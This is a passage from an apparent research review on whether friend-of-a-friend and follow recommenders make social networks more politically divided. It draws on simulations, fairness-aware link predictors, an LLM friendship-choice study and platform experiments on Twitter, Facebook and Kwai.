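Suppose a network has two groups of 1,000 people, with a 2% chance of a tie between any two people in the same group and a 0.2% chance between any two in different groups. The average person then has 20 ties within the group and two outside it, so about 9% of ties are between groups. Closing a random open triangle would create a tie between groups about 17% of the time, and about 50% of all unlinked pairs are between groups. A recommender that closed open triangles at random would therefore raise the share of ties between groups, as Abebe and colleagues proved.

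But most recommenders rank their candidates. Suppose this one ranks them by the number of shared contacts. On average, an unlinked pair in the same group shares

1,000 × 0.02² + 1,000 × 0.002² = 0.404 contacts

and a pair in different groups shares

2 × 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.08 contacts

The number of shared contacts closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare and independent events. With an average of m, the chance of exactly k shared contacts is e^(−m) m^k / k!, which gives these totals for the whole network:

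| Shared contacts | Unlinked pairs within groups | Unlinked pairs between groups | Cross-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654,000 | 921,000 | 58% |
| One | 264,000 | 74,000 | 22% |
| Two | 53,000 | 2,900 | 5% |
| Three or more | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |

Linking friends of friends at random makes the network more mixed, while suggesting the pairs with the most shared contacts makes it more divided. Among pairs with one shared contact, 22% are between groups, compared with 9% of existing ties. Among pairs with two or more, the share is lower than among existing ties. The average person has about 400 friends of friends, 77 of them in the other group. About eight of the 400 share three or more contacts with that person, enough to fill a box of three suggestions, and nearly all of the eight are in the person's own group.

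Many recommenders fall between these two. In the model by Santos and colleagues, the chance of a suggestion grows with the number of shared contacts raised to the power η. In this network, 17% of suggestions are between groups when η is 1, 13% when it is 2 and just under 10% when it is 3. The suggestions become more one-sided than the existing ties only when η is a little above 3. In the city with the dam, where 20% of ties linked opposite sides of the dispute, this threshold was about 2, so the same value of η can make one network more divided and another more mixed.

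The starting level of division matters just as much. The next table keeps the two groups and the average of 22 ties per person but varies the number of ties between groups.

| Existing ties | Random open triangles | Pairs with three or more shared contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 44% |
| 20% | 32% | 11% |
| 9% | 17% | 1% |
| 2% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The ranking increases division most in moderately divided networks. In the least divided network, even the pairs with the most shared contacts are slightly more likely to cross groups than the existing ties are. In the most divided one, the ranking removes nearly all suggestions between groups, but only 2% of ties were between groups to begin with, so the network can't become much more divided.

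This example leaves out the tight clusters in real networks, such as workplaces and football clubs. If a club has members from both sides, many pairs on opposite sides will share a dozen contacts, and a ranking by shared contacts will put them at the top. The 1% is therefore not an estimate for any platform.

### The starting network

Cinus and colleagues tested the effect of the starting network by simulating recommenders on networks with different levels of initial homophily, including some that already contained echo chambers.

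One study compared four recommenders: the directed Jaccard index, Personalized PageRank, SALSA, and one that favours people with similar opinions. It also used two models of how opinions change. In the first, a bounded confidence model, people are influenced only by those whose opinions are fairly close to their own. The second, an "epistemological" model, is based on how people form beliefs.

The recommenders could strengthen echo chambers significantly, but only when the network started with considerable homophily. They had a negligible effect on networks that already contained echo chambers. The second table shows a similar pattern, in which ranking by shared contacts has little left to remove once a network is deeply divided.

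This seems to contradict Santos and colleagues, whose recommender created two camps even though opinions started at random. The results probably differ because people in their model reinforce one another's opinions. A tight cluster can therefore drift to one side by itself, and the recommender only has to keep clusters tight. In a bounded confidence model, people move towards opinions that others already hold, so a recommender based on shared contacts has more effect when ties and opinions are already aligned.

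The starting balance of opinion matters too. In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2019) simulated 100,000 users on fixed networks, each choosing between two opinions. If 30% of the posts in a user's feed supported opinion A, the user had a 30% chance of adopting it. Perra and Rocha compared four ways of ordering the feed: at random, oldest first, newest first, and posts matching the user's current opinion first.

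When the two opinions started with equal support, none of the feeds changed their overall shares. When the split was 20 to 80, only the feed that favoured users' own opinions changed the shares. It shrank the minority, mostly within the first 200 steps, because many users in the majority no longer saw any minority posts and so could not be won over. An audit of the same feed could therefore find different effects in a close election and in a dispute where one side is badly outnumbered. The effects of filtering were also stronger in networks where people's friends knew one another, and weaker where some users had far more contacts than others.

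### Five scoring rules

*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) varied both the scoring rule and each group's preference for its own members. Its main networks had 1,000 users, 30% in a minority, and about 30,000 follow ties. In each of 30 rounds, every user followed the top suggestion and dropped a random existing tie, so the recommender added about as many ties in total as the network began with.

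The five rules were Personalized PageRank, a version of Twitter's "Who to Follow", a count of two-step paths, a count of accounts that both users follow, and Node2Vec, which compares accounts by their embeddings. None of them used information about the groups.

The first three rules behaved much alike, and a fairly small change in the starting network reversed their effect on the minority. When both groups preferred their own members with a strength of 0.8 (where 0.5 means no preference), these rules directed both groups' new ties towards the majority. When the preference was 0.7 in the majority and 0.9 in the minority, they instead increased the share of the minority's ties that stayed within the minority.

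Popularity probably explains the disagreement. Of the five rules, all but Node2Vec made the most-followed accounts even more popular. If one group has most of those accounts, its members end up with a larger share of their ties inside their own group, while the other group's members end up with a larger share outside theirs. A single cross-group share for the whole network could hide both changes.

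When only one group preferred its own members, the other two rules, common follows and Node2Vec, made the two groups' shares of within-group ties more alike, while the first three kept adding ties within the group with the preference. But when both groups had a preference of 0.8, common follows and Node2Vec slowly increased the share of ties within the minority. So Zhang and colleagues' finding that matching people by embeddings raised homophily doesn't apply to every embedding or every network.

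Ferrara and colleagues had users accept every suggestion, citing earlier simulations in which the acceptance rule made little difference. That can't be true of every acceptance rule, since a strong preference for one's own side changes which suggestions become ties. They also didn't check their results against real networks, so the study is better evidence that scoring rules differ than that any particular one is safe.

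### Compared with what?

A recommender can look harmful or harmless in a simulation depending on what happens without it. Dantas Franco and colleagues chose a model in which people who get random suggestions always end up agreeing, so that any polarisation must come from the recommender. In bounded confidence models, people who get random suggestions can still split into two camps, so a recommender counts as a cause only if it makes the polarisation worse.

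Dantas Franco and colleagues compared suggestions based on shared contacts with suggestions based on similar opinions. For the second kind, the chance of a suggestion falls with the distance between two people's opinions, raised to a power β. Averaged over 50 runs per setting, both kinds polarised the population once they were strong enough, but opinion matching did so when β was near 1, while suggestions based on shared contacts needed a higher exponent.

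Which algorithm appears more polarising also depends on the measure used. Opinion matching produced the widest spread of opinions and typically split the network into two equal camps. Strong reliance on shared contacts produced a smaller spread but more disconnected pieces, with one large majority and many small opposing groups. The unequal group sizes explain part of the difference in spread. If everyone holds an opinion of 9 or −9, the standard deviation is 9 when the camps are equal but 5.4 when they are split 90 to 10.

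*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* uses yet another baseline. It simulates 100 people, half on each side of a yes-or-no question, and varies how often they copy a neighbour's opinion and how often they replace a tie. "Local" replacement, which represents a recommender, connects a person to a like-minded friend of a friend. The baseline is "global" replacement, which represents free choice and connects them to any like-minded person in the network. The paper runs each setting 500 times on three types of network.

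Frequent global replacement split the network into two camps of about equal size. Local replacement produced many more echo chambers, defined as groups of at least two people who all agree and have no ties to the rest of the network. These groups were smallest in the network with the tightest clusters, where the most common size was about 8% of the population. The two opinions also ended up more evenly balanced than with global replacement, and the paper counts a more even balance as more polarisation.

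Much of this difference comes from how far people can reach when they replace a tie. A friend of a friend is always in the same connected piece of the network, so local replacement can never rejoin a piece that has broken away, while global replacement can. People are also easy to cut off because they average only four ties each, and the number of echo chambers fell when they had more. The baseline lets people pick any like-minded stranger in the network, a reach most people would not have without a recommender. The simulation therefore shows that a search limited to friends of friends breaks up a sparse network, but not that recommenders increase division compared with ordinary social life.

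*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) compares a recommender based on shared contacts with random suggestions. In one test with 100 runs of each, the recommender produced 60% more closed triangles, but the other measures hardly differed. Measuring only triangles would have made the recommender look powerful.

### Who gets dropped

Most of these simulations remove a tie whenever they add one. This keeps the network's density constant and is fairly realistic, since people have limited attention. But it means that every change to the network involves choosing which tie to remove as well as which to add.

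| Simulation | Who is added | Who is dropped | How opinions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinus and colleagues | A suggested account | A random contact | Bounded confidence, or the epistemological model |
| Ferrara and colleagues | The top suggestion | A random contact | Not at all |
| Dantas Franco and colleagues | A suggestion drawn by score | A random contact | People reinforce one another |
| *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* | A like-minded person | One of the existing contacts | People copy a random contact |
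| Zhao and colleagues | The author of a post the user agrees with | Only someone the user disagrees with | Bounded confidence |

The same recommender can increase or reduce the number of ties between groups, depending on which contacts people drop. In the network of 2,000 people, suppose everyone accepts random friend-of-a-friend suggestions, 17% of which are between groups. If people drop contacts at random, 9% of the ties they lose are between groups, so every 100 replacements produce a net gain of about eight ties between groups. If they always drop a contact from another group, every 100 replacements produce a net loss of 83.

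People can be less strict than that and still cancel out the recommender's effect. If they drop any given opponent about twice as readily as any given ally, 17% of the ties lost will be between groups, the same share as among the ties gained. If they drop opponents more readily than that, the network becomes more divided, even though the recommender by itself would mix it.

In the model by Zhao and colleagues, users unfollow only people whose posts they disagree with, and replace them only with people whose recommended posts they agree with. The network therefore tends to sort by opinion even when recommendations are random, which may be why the recommender based on shared contacts added so little.

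Evidence on how users actually behave is limited. Martel and colleagues found a partisan gap in blocking far above the break-even rate of two, but the users were blocking strangers who had just followed them, and people may tolerate more from contacts they chose. Tokita and colleagues looked at existing followers and found only a small effect.

### How people influence one another

A tie between groups can move opinions closer together or further apart, depending on the opinion model. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, with Ana at 0.5 and Finn at −0.3, and Ana starts to see Finn's posts. If people move a tenth of the way towards whatever they read, Ana moves to 0.42. In a bounded confidence model where people ignore views more than 0.45 from their own, Ana stays at 0.5. If people instead move away from views they find distant, Ana might move to 0.58. A recommender that suggests Finn therefore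 reduces polarisation in the first model, leaves it unchanged in the second and increases it in the third.

Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends largely on the opinion model, according to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (Gezha and Kozitsin, 2026). The paper also reports mixed evidence on which model is right: laboratory experiments typically find that people move towards the opinions they encounter, while observational studies of online networks support bounded confidence and movement away from opponents.

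These two kinds of evidence may not conflict. Participants in a laboratory usually read what the researcher gives them, whereas people online can scroll past it. Observational studies also have trouble separating influence from selection. If two users drift apart after a quarrel, their posts may have caused it, or each may have been listening to other people.

Even within one opinion model, the result can depend on how tolerant people are. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, used a bounded confidence model with 500 people and no network at all. Opinions ran from 0 to 1. People met in pairs and, if their opinions were no further apart than a tolerance ε, both adopted the average. To imitate an algorithm, the researchers made the chance of two people meeting proportional to

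(distance between their opinions)^(−γ)

so that a higher γ meant more meetings between people who already agreed.

Without this bias, a population with a tolerance of 0.35 reached consensus. With it, further groups began to appear once γ reached 1.3. At a tolerance of 0.32, the population usually split in two at a γ of about 1.6. Above a tolerance of 0.4, the population always reached consensus eventually, but the bias made this take far longer. Depending on a population's tolerance, then, the same strength of bias can either divide it or only delay agreement. The delay could still matter in practice, because an election may take place before the population reaches consensus.

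Zhao and colleagues set their tolerance at 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.225 on the scale used by Sîrbu and colleagues. They chose this value because it is close to the point where populations form two camps, but still allows some populations to reach consensus. It is well suited to finding differences between recommenders, but those differences might be smaller in a population that is more firmly united or divided.

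The simulations had 500 users who each followed about 15 accounts and saw ten recommended posts at a time. They varied how strongly users influenced one another, how readily users switched whom they followed, how often they reposted, and whether the recommender relied on shared contacts or similar opinions. Combining these settings produced 1,024 scenarios, each run 36 times.

The main question was whether the network segregates before or after opinions polarise. The answer depends largely on the relative speed of the two processes. Two runs used random recommendations and the same rate of tie switching. In the run where opinions changed quickly, users formed opposing camps before their ties had sorted by opinion. When opinions changed a tenth as fast, the ties sorted first.

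The choice of recommender mattered most when influence and switching were about equally strong. Matching by opinion then made the network more likely to segregate first, but in some scenarios where influence was much stronger than switching, it made this less likely. Among populations that eventually reached consensus, opinion matching also reduced temporary polarisation. A researcher who measured division halfway through could therefore rank the two recommenders differently from one who measured it at the end.

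Reposting also affected whether polarisation lasted. Populations that segregated first almost always reached consensus in the end when there was no reposting, but a substantial share of them stayed polarised when there was. One reason is that reposts carry other people's opinions, so Ana may agree with Ben but unfollow him because he reposted something she disagrees with. This can't happen in models where people share only their own views.

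Not every result depends on the opinion model. Cinus and colleagues found that the effect of recommenders depended on initial homophily in both of the opinion models they used. A result that holds across very different models deserves more trust than one found in only one, though both models could still be wrong about how people respond to opponents.

### What platforms could measure

Platforms could replace several of these assumptions with data, most easily the one about the starting network. A platform has the full list of follow ties and can measure how many are between groups and how tightly people cluster, provided it can identify users' sides without relying on those ties. These measurements would show whether the network is in the range where simulations find a large effect or is already so divided that little can change.

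The platform can test the scoring rule without knowing the formula. It could compare the cross-group share of all candidates on each user's shortlist with the share among the top three. In the network of 2,000 people, these shares would be about 19% and 1% for a recommender that ranks by shared contacts. The platform could also estimate η by checking how quickly the chance of being suggested rises with the number of shared contacts.

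The logs also record whom people drop. The platform could compare how often users unfollow or mute opponents with how often they do so to allies they have followed for equally long. The break-even rate of two applies only to the example network, but a platform could calculate its own. It should count mutes as well as unfollows, because a muted contact is still a follow tie but no longer an exposure tie.

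Measuring the baseline, meaning the ties people would form without the recommender, requires an experiment in which the platform withholds suggestions from a random set of users. Logs record only the ties people formed with the recommender switched on, and it may have influenced even those they found by themselves. The experimental comparison would still be imperfect, because the friends of users in the random set would still be getting suggestions.

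Influence between people is the hardest thing to measure, because platforms record what users do rather than what they think. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly vary which opponents' posts people see and survey the same people several times. They would also need to include opponents whose views range from close to each person's own to far from it, because the models agree fairly well about contact between people with similar views and differ mainly when views are further apart.

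## Link predictors tested on real networks, and versions built to cross groups

Besides simulating how a recommender affects people, researchers can run its link predictor, the part that scores possible ties, on a recorded network and compare its predictions with the ties people actually formed.

To test a link predictor, researchers usually hide some of a network's ties, often 20–40%, and let the predictor learn from the rest. The predictor then scores the hidden ties along with pairs that have no tie, and the researchers count how many hidden ties rank near the top. They often summarise the results with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random hidden tie scores higher than a random pair with no tie, counting equal scores as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

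### Why the test rewards within-group guesses

In the city where 80% of ties are within a camp, a predictor that uses only which side people are on gives every same-side pair a score of 1 and every other pair 0. About half of the unlinked pairs are on the same side, so the hidden tie scores higher than the unlinked pair in 40% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.5), lower in 10% and the same in the rest, for an AUC of 0.65. The predictor does noticeably better than chance without any information about who knows whom.

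A predictor can also score well overall while missing many between-group ties. If researchers hide 1,000 of the city's ties, about 800 are within groups and 200 between them. A predictor that finds 90% of the within-group ties but only 40% of the between-group ties recovers 80% overall.

The town of eight shows how such a gap can arise. If each of its ten friendships is hidden in turn, the five pairs of supporters still share at least one contact each. Ana and Eva share none, and neither do Ben and Finn, so the common-neighbours score rates both between-group ties the same as strangers with no contacts in common. The three friendships among opponents also score zero, because Finn's friends in the group don't know one another. A report that the method can find five of the eight within-group ties would not show that all five are between supporters.

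### Scoring the two kinds of tie separately

In *FairLP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested six link predictors on samples of Google+ (4,417 people), Facebook (1,050) and DBLP, a computer science bibliography (10,000). The predictors included common neighbours, Adamic–Adar, PageRank and node2vec. The groups were men and women, and 15–26% of ties ran between them.

The predictors did well, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.97. But on every network, every predictor recovered a smaller share of between-gender ties than of same-gender ties, by 19 to 30 percentage points. No method was consistently the worst, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the networks.

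Li and colleagues attribute the gap to between-gender ties being sparser. In all three networks, same-gender pairs were about three times as likely to have a tie as mixed pairs. To test this explanation, they edited the training data, adding between-gender ties and removing same-gender ones until both kinds were equally dense. They chose pairs with few shared contacts to disturb the network as little as possible. The gap shrank to between 10 and 24 points, so density seems to explain only part of it. AUCs also fell, to between 0.63 and 0.87. Some of the narrowing is less welcome, because removing same-gender ties works partly by making the predictor worse at finding them.

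### The mix of the predictions

A predictor could miss most hidden between-group ties and still predict plenty of others. Its effect on division depends on how mixed its predictions are, whether or not they are correct. Masrour, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, added predicted ties to the network and compared its modularity with that of the actual one:

modularity reduction = (actual modularity − predicted modularity) / actual modularity

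The table gives the AUC followed by the reduction in gender sorting. A positive reduction means the predictions made the network less sorted than it really was, and a negative one means they made it more sorted.

| Method | Dutch school class | Facebook | Google+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.65 / −0.50 | 0.83 / −0.15 | 0.79 / 0.09 |
| Adamic–Adar | 0.66 / −0.38 | 0.84 / 0.22 | 0.87 / −0.30 |
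| Preferential attachment | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.46 | 0.90 / −2.94 |
| DeepWalk (embeddings) | 0.53 / −0.05 | 0.95 / 0.09 | 0.77 / 0.17 |

Only DeepWalk came close to a consistent result, and none of the four link predictors increased sorting on all three networks. On Google+, preferential attachment was the most accurate method and also increased sorting the most, producing a network almost four times as sorted as the real one. It scores a pair of accounts by multiplying their numbers of contacts, so if most of the popular accounts belong to men, it will mostly link men to men.

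The numbers need some caution. The school class had only 26 pupils. In the Facebook sample, same-gender pairs were only 13% more likely to be friends than other pairs, so the percentage reduction applies to a gap that was already small. Li and colleagues' Facebook sample was almost the same size, but its same-gender pairs were nearly three times as likely to be friends as other pairs.

Gender is also a different kind of division from politics. Warton and colleagues used the political Twitter data from 2010, treating retweets and mentions as ties among 22,405 users. They gave nearly every user the top suggestion by common neighbours and assumed that everyone accepted. This added 21,868 ties, over a third of the original number, yet modularity fell by only 0.008, from 0.417, so the suggestions must have been about as sorted as the existing ties. This is evidence that friend-of-a-friend suggestions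 will do little to mix a divided network, but the result is also much milder than the loop that the first view predicts.

Dividing users into two groups doesn't suit countries with many parties. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) placed users of real Twitter networks on several scales, each measuring attitudes to an issue in public debate. They then simulated well-known recommenders, assuming that people's opinions move towards those of their contacts. Some recommenders increased polarisation and others reduced it.

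Newer predictors often use graph neural networks, which build each account's embedding by repeatedly combining it with its contacts' embeddings. If most of Ana's contacts support the dam, her embedding will come to resemble theirs. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, tested two such networks and node2vec on data that included political blogs. They measured bias separately for pairs one, two, three or more steps apart, by comparing how much contact each group had with a given group at that distance. The predictions were usually most biased at the distances where the data were most biased, so the newer methods still reproduced the division in the data they were trained on.

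### Training against an adversary

A link predictor can still infer people's politics when that information is removed from its data. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) found in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* that recommenders come to represent users' ideological positions from minimal data that any platform has. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied the same process in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, using more than 2.5 million friend recommendations that X made to 682 volunteers over a year.

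Adversarial training is meant to remove information about group membership from the embeddings. Masrour and colleagues' version, called FLIP, has three parts. DeepWalk learns an embedding for each person from random walks through the network. A link predictor takes two people's embeddings and predicts whether they have a tie. An adversary takes the same embeddings and predicts whether the two people are in the same group.

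Training then adjusts the embeddings to minimise

(1 − α) × walk error − α × adversary's error + β × link error

Because of the minus sign, embeddings score better when the adversary gets more pairs wrong. Every other batch of data trains only the adversary, so that it adapts as the embeddings change. If training succeeds, the embeddings still help to predict ties but can no longer be used to tell whether a pair crosses groups. Masrour and colleagues had the adversary classify pairs because, with an adversary that predicted each person's group, the link predictor might still favour within-group ties.

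On Facebook, FLIP reduced modularity by 0.35, compared with 0.09 for DeepWalk, but its AUC was lower, at 0.86 against 0.95. On Google+, FLIP's modularity reduction was only slightly larger, at 0.21 against 0.17, and its AUC was higher, at 0.86 against 0.77. The higher AUC does not show that fairness improved the Google+ predictions, because FLIP also predicted ties with a neural network, while the plain DeepWalk version used a simpler statistical model, and the paper does not report results for FLIP with the adversary switched off.

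When Li and colleagues tested FLIP on their own networks, it still recovered 18 to 21 points fewer of the between-gender ties. A predictor can therefore suggest more ties between groups without getting much better at identifying the ones people form.

### Changing the ranking instead

Re-ranking leaves the predictor alone and changes the order of its suggestions. The simplest form adds a bonus for crossing groups:

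new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × d

where d is 1 if the two people are in different groups and 0 if they are not. Using the Jaccard index, Ana's score is 0.67 with Dev, 0.40 with Finn and zero with Gus, with whom she shares no contacts. At a λ of 0.8, Dev stays just ahead of Finn, by 0.53 to 0.52. At 0.7, Finn leads by 0.58 to 0.47. At 0.5, Gus also overtakes Dev, by 0.50 to 0.33, although nothing in the network suggests that Ana would want to know him. A small bonus chooses between plausible candidates, while a large one starts to suggest strangers.

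Masrour and colleagues tried a related method that reversed the 3% of yes-or-no predictions whose reversal would lower modularity most. Applied to DeepWalk on Facebook, it lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.90 and raised the modularity reduction from 0.09 to 0.50, losing less accuracy than FLIP and mixing the groups more. On Google+, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.73 and the modularity reduction reached 1.51. A value above 1 means more ties between men and women than expected by chance, so the method had overcorrected.

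A quota sets the composition of the list of suggestions. Warton and colleagues tested the most extreme quota, in which left- and right-leaning users got suggestions only from the opposite side. Modularity fell by 0.173, about 20 times as much as with ordinary suggestions. They did not hide any ties, so they estimated the loss in suggestion quality by counting shared contacts. On average, the top suggestion had 83% as many shared contacts as the best available candidate. A milder score, which favoured pairs where one person's contacts were much more one-sided than the other's, cut modularity by 0.082, and its top suggestion had 91% as many shared contacts as the best candidate.

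About 3,000 users got no suggestions under the strict quota because they shared no contacts with anyone on the other side. These are presumably among the people a platform would most want to reach. Marey and colleagues warn more generally that the easiest way to raise the number of predicted between-group ties is to add them where the groups already mix, which does little for people in one-sided parts of the network.

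They also found that how much a correction reduces accuracy depends on the distance between the two people. Adjusting scores for pairs two steps apart could reduce accuracy substantially, since many hidden ties are between friends of friends. Adjusting scores for more distant pairs had little effect on accuracy. This is a problem for platforms because most link recommenders suggest friends of friends.

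Another approach sets the quota to match the existing network. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, point out that a common fairness test compares only the average scores of within-group and between-group pairs. If Ana's two same-side candidates score 0.9 and 0.1 and two from the other side score 0.5 each, the averages are equal, but a same-side candidate ranks first. Their method, MORAL, trains a separate predictor for each type of pair (in the town, two supporters, two opponents, or one of each) and merges the rankings. They evaluate the merged ranking by comparing the mix of pair types in the top one, top two, top three and so on with the mix in the data, giving the highest places the most weight.

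This standard protects both groups, including the opponents whose friendships the common-neighbours method could not predict. But it also preserves any existing division. In the city, where 20% of ties are between groups, a simplified version with two types of tie gives a penalty of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 for ranking an ally first and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 for ranking an opponent first. To make the network more mixed, a platform would need a target above 20% for ties between groups.

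Even a more mixed set of ties may not change opinions much. Mihaila's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Polarisation and Influence in Online Social Networks*, applied the bonus to node2vec on 350 synthetic networks and then simulated how opinions spread. Accuracy fell, and the effect on polarisation was negligible.

### Language models as predictors of ties

A language model can predict ties from descriptions of people, without any network to learn from. Chang and colleagues, who found that models exaggerate political sorting, as noted earlier, told a model to act as a person of a given gender, age, race, religion and party, then asked it to choose friends from a list of other people. The resulting networks resembled real friendship networks in density, clustering and connectedness, so a test of structure alone would not have detected the exaggerated sorting. Similarly, a link predictor can have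 a high AUC and still miss between-group ties.

Their main results came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models they tested, all from 2024, exaggerated the role of politics even more. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no friendships crossed party lines and the network split in two. Greater capability did not reduce the exaggeration in these tests, though newer models may behave differently.

To test whether party was standing in for another trait, such as religion, the researchers shuffled the traits to break any link between them. Political sorting was still by far the strongest. When they prompted the model to explain its choices, its explanations included party in 87% of cases and religion, the next most common reason, in 43%. Giving each person interests did not reduce political sorting either, because the model had also generated the interests, assigning "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats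 and 0.2% of Republicans.

Real follow ties look quite different. *Who Follows Whom* (2026) examined ties among 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to US voter records and found that geographic closeness was the strongest predictor, age and race mattered quite a lot, and party played a relatively minor role. Some of the political sorting came from people following others who lived nearby. Chang and colleagues' descriptions left out where people lived, so their models could not have used the best predictor. That may explain part of the exaggeration, and testing richer descriptions would be a sensible next step. For now, a platform that used a language model to score suggestions would risk dividing its network more than its users' own choices had.

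### Predicted ties and accepted ties

All these tests treat a missing tie as a wrong answer, but the tie may be missing only because Ana has never come across Gus. If a re-ranked list suggests him and she would gladly accept, the test still counts the suggestion as an error. On any platform that already suggests accounts, some of the hidden ties exist because of those suggestions, so the tests also give a new predictor credit for imitating the old one.

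The loss of accuracy from a correction is therefore a poor measure of what a platform would lose. Suppose users accept 14% of suggestions from their own side and 5% from the other, roughly the follow-back rates in the first bot experiment. If 10% of suggestions are between groups, 1,000 suggestions produce about 131 new ties, five of them between groups. If a quota raises that share to 50%, the same number of suggestions produces 95 new ties, 25 of them between groups. The platform loses more than a quarter of its new ties but gets five times as many between groups.

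Users may respond differently to suggestions than to strangers who follow them first. Warton and colleagues acknowledge that measuring acceptance would probably require testing their method on a live platform. They instead assumed that users are more likely to accept a suggestion when they share more contacts with the suggested person. This is plausible on average, but they had no data on whether it holds for opponents.

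## What happened when platforms introduced or varied follow suggestions

On a live platform, researchers can observe whether people accept or ignore suggestions instead of assuming how they would respond. The best opportunities to study the effects of suggestions come when a company introduces a recommender or randomly varies the suggestions users see. Companies have done both, and the suggestions clearly changed the networks. Their effect on political division is much less clear, because most of the researchers did not record which political side users were on.

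### Twitter and Facebook before and after launch

Su and colleagues compared the four weeks before Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" in 2010 with the four weeks after. New follows rose from an average of 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. They counted all follows instead of clicks on suggestions, because someone who clicks may have been about to follow the account anyway, and someone who ignores the button may follow the account later from its profile. Twitter released no other major product in those weeks, so the recommender probably caused most of the increase, although people might have formed some of these ties later without it.

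Accounts of every size gained followers faster, but the increase was largest for popular ones. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers attracted new followers about 15% faster than before, and those with more than 100,000 about 50% faster. Friend-of-a-friend methods suggest accounts roughly in proportion to their follower counts, so they add about the same percentage to every account's following. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers were growing by about 0.1% a day, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. Adding 0.05 percentage points to both rates would speed up the growth of the largest accounts by half, but that of the small ones by only a sixth. In data from October 2015, users also accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion.

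As a result, the share of new follows that went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%. This shift favours the side of a dispute that has more famous accounts, but if most famous accounts belong to footballers and singers, it gives the two sides more contacts in common. Su and colleagues did not measure ties between groups, and left the effect on the diversity of information to later work.

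Their data do allow a rough test of the first view. In the model by Asikainen and colleagues, a recommender makes a network more divided by raising c, the share of meetings that come through friends of friends. On Twitter, 72% of new follows closed at least one triangle before the launch and 75% afterwards. If we treat these shares as c and reuse the earlier example, where the preference for one's own group was 0.7, the cross-group share of ties would eventually fall from about 20.3% to 19.4%.

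This calculation is crude, partly because some follows close a triangle by chance. It also assumes that people keep their preference when they choose among friends of friends, which Abebe and colleagues dispute. But it suggests that a recommender can't raise closure much on a network where most new ties already close triangles. The median number of triangles per follow rose more, from five to seven, because the recommender favoured candidates who shared many contacts with the user, a ranking effect that the calculation leaves out.

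Facebook's "People You May Know" had a larger effect on the number of new ties. *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (Malik and Pfeffer, 2016) analysed friendships in Facebook's New Orleans network. The data, which other researchers had collected from visible profiles, covered about half of the network's users. Malik and Pfeffer fitted one curve to the daily number of new friendships before the feature's launch on 26 March 2008 and another to the number after it, then measured the gap between the curves on that date. The network had been gaining an average of 314 friendships a day, and the launch added between 201 and 319 more, depending on how much they smoothed the data.

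The average number of triangles closed by each new friendship also rose, from about 6.0 to 9.9. If people's other friendships stayed as they were, the extra ones must have closed roughly 14 to 16 triangles each. People brought together by the recommender therefore seem to have had more than twice as many mutual friends as people who found each other without it. This is consistent with a ranking that relies heavily on mutual friends, the kind most likely to keep suggestions within groups in a moderately divided network. But two people with 15 mutual friends may be old classmates who vote differently, and Malik and Pfeffer had no data on that.

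Many of these friendships would probably not have formed soon without the recommender. Zignani and colleagues, cited by Malik and Pfeffer, analysed the same data and found that about 60% of the increase consisted of ties that had been possible for more than six months.

### Experiments that changed the suggestions

Unlike a launch, an experiment inside IBM could show how recommenders differ. Daly, Geyer and Millen (2010) divided users of SocialBlue, the company's internal social network, into groups of about 600 and gave each group suggestions from only one of four recommenders. According to Su and colleagues, the friend-of-a-friend recommender brought disproportionate gains to popular users, as it later did on Twitter. Another IBM system, described in *Do you know?*, suggested colleagues one at a time with detailed reasons for each choice, and greatly increased the number of connections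 over four months. These results confirm that suggestions change a network and that the effect depends on the formula, but a company's internal network is unlikely to contain political camps.

*People You May Know* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a large randomised experiment on the short-video platform Kwai. Friend suggestions made users' personal networks larger, denser, more reciprocal and more diverse, and the effects accumulated over time. People just starting to build their networks were among those who responded most, which fits Asikainen and colleagues' advice to intervene early.

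Networks became both denser and more diversified, and the two changes can happen together. Ana has three contacts, and one of the three possible ties among them exists, which is 33%. If she adds five members of a football club who all know one another, 11 of the 28 possible ties among her contacts exist, or 39%, and she now has contacts in a second social circle. The club's members may or may not support the dam, so more diversified networks don't necessarily contain more ties between political groups.

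An experiment at Twitter came closer to varying how mixed the suggestions were. In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019) studied 4.2 million people who joined in 2016. Twitter's system selected dozens of candidate accounts for each newcomer, using phone and email contacts and the people close to them in the network. The researchers sorted these accounts into clusters that tended to have the same followers. About 500,000 newcomers had enough candidates in three clusters to take part.

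Some of these newcomers got 20 suggestions from their largest cluster, and others got ten from each of their two largest. A third group got seven from each of their two largest and six from their third largest, and a control group saw Twitter's usual list. Newcomers could follow any number of these accounts.

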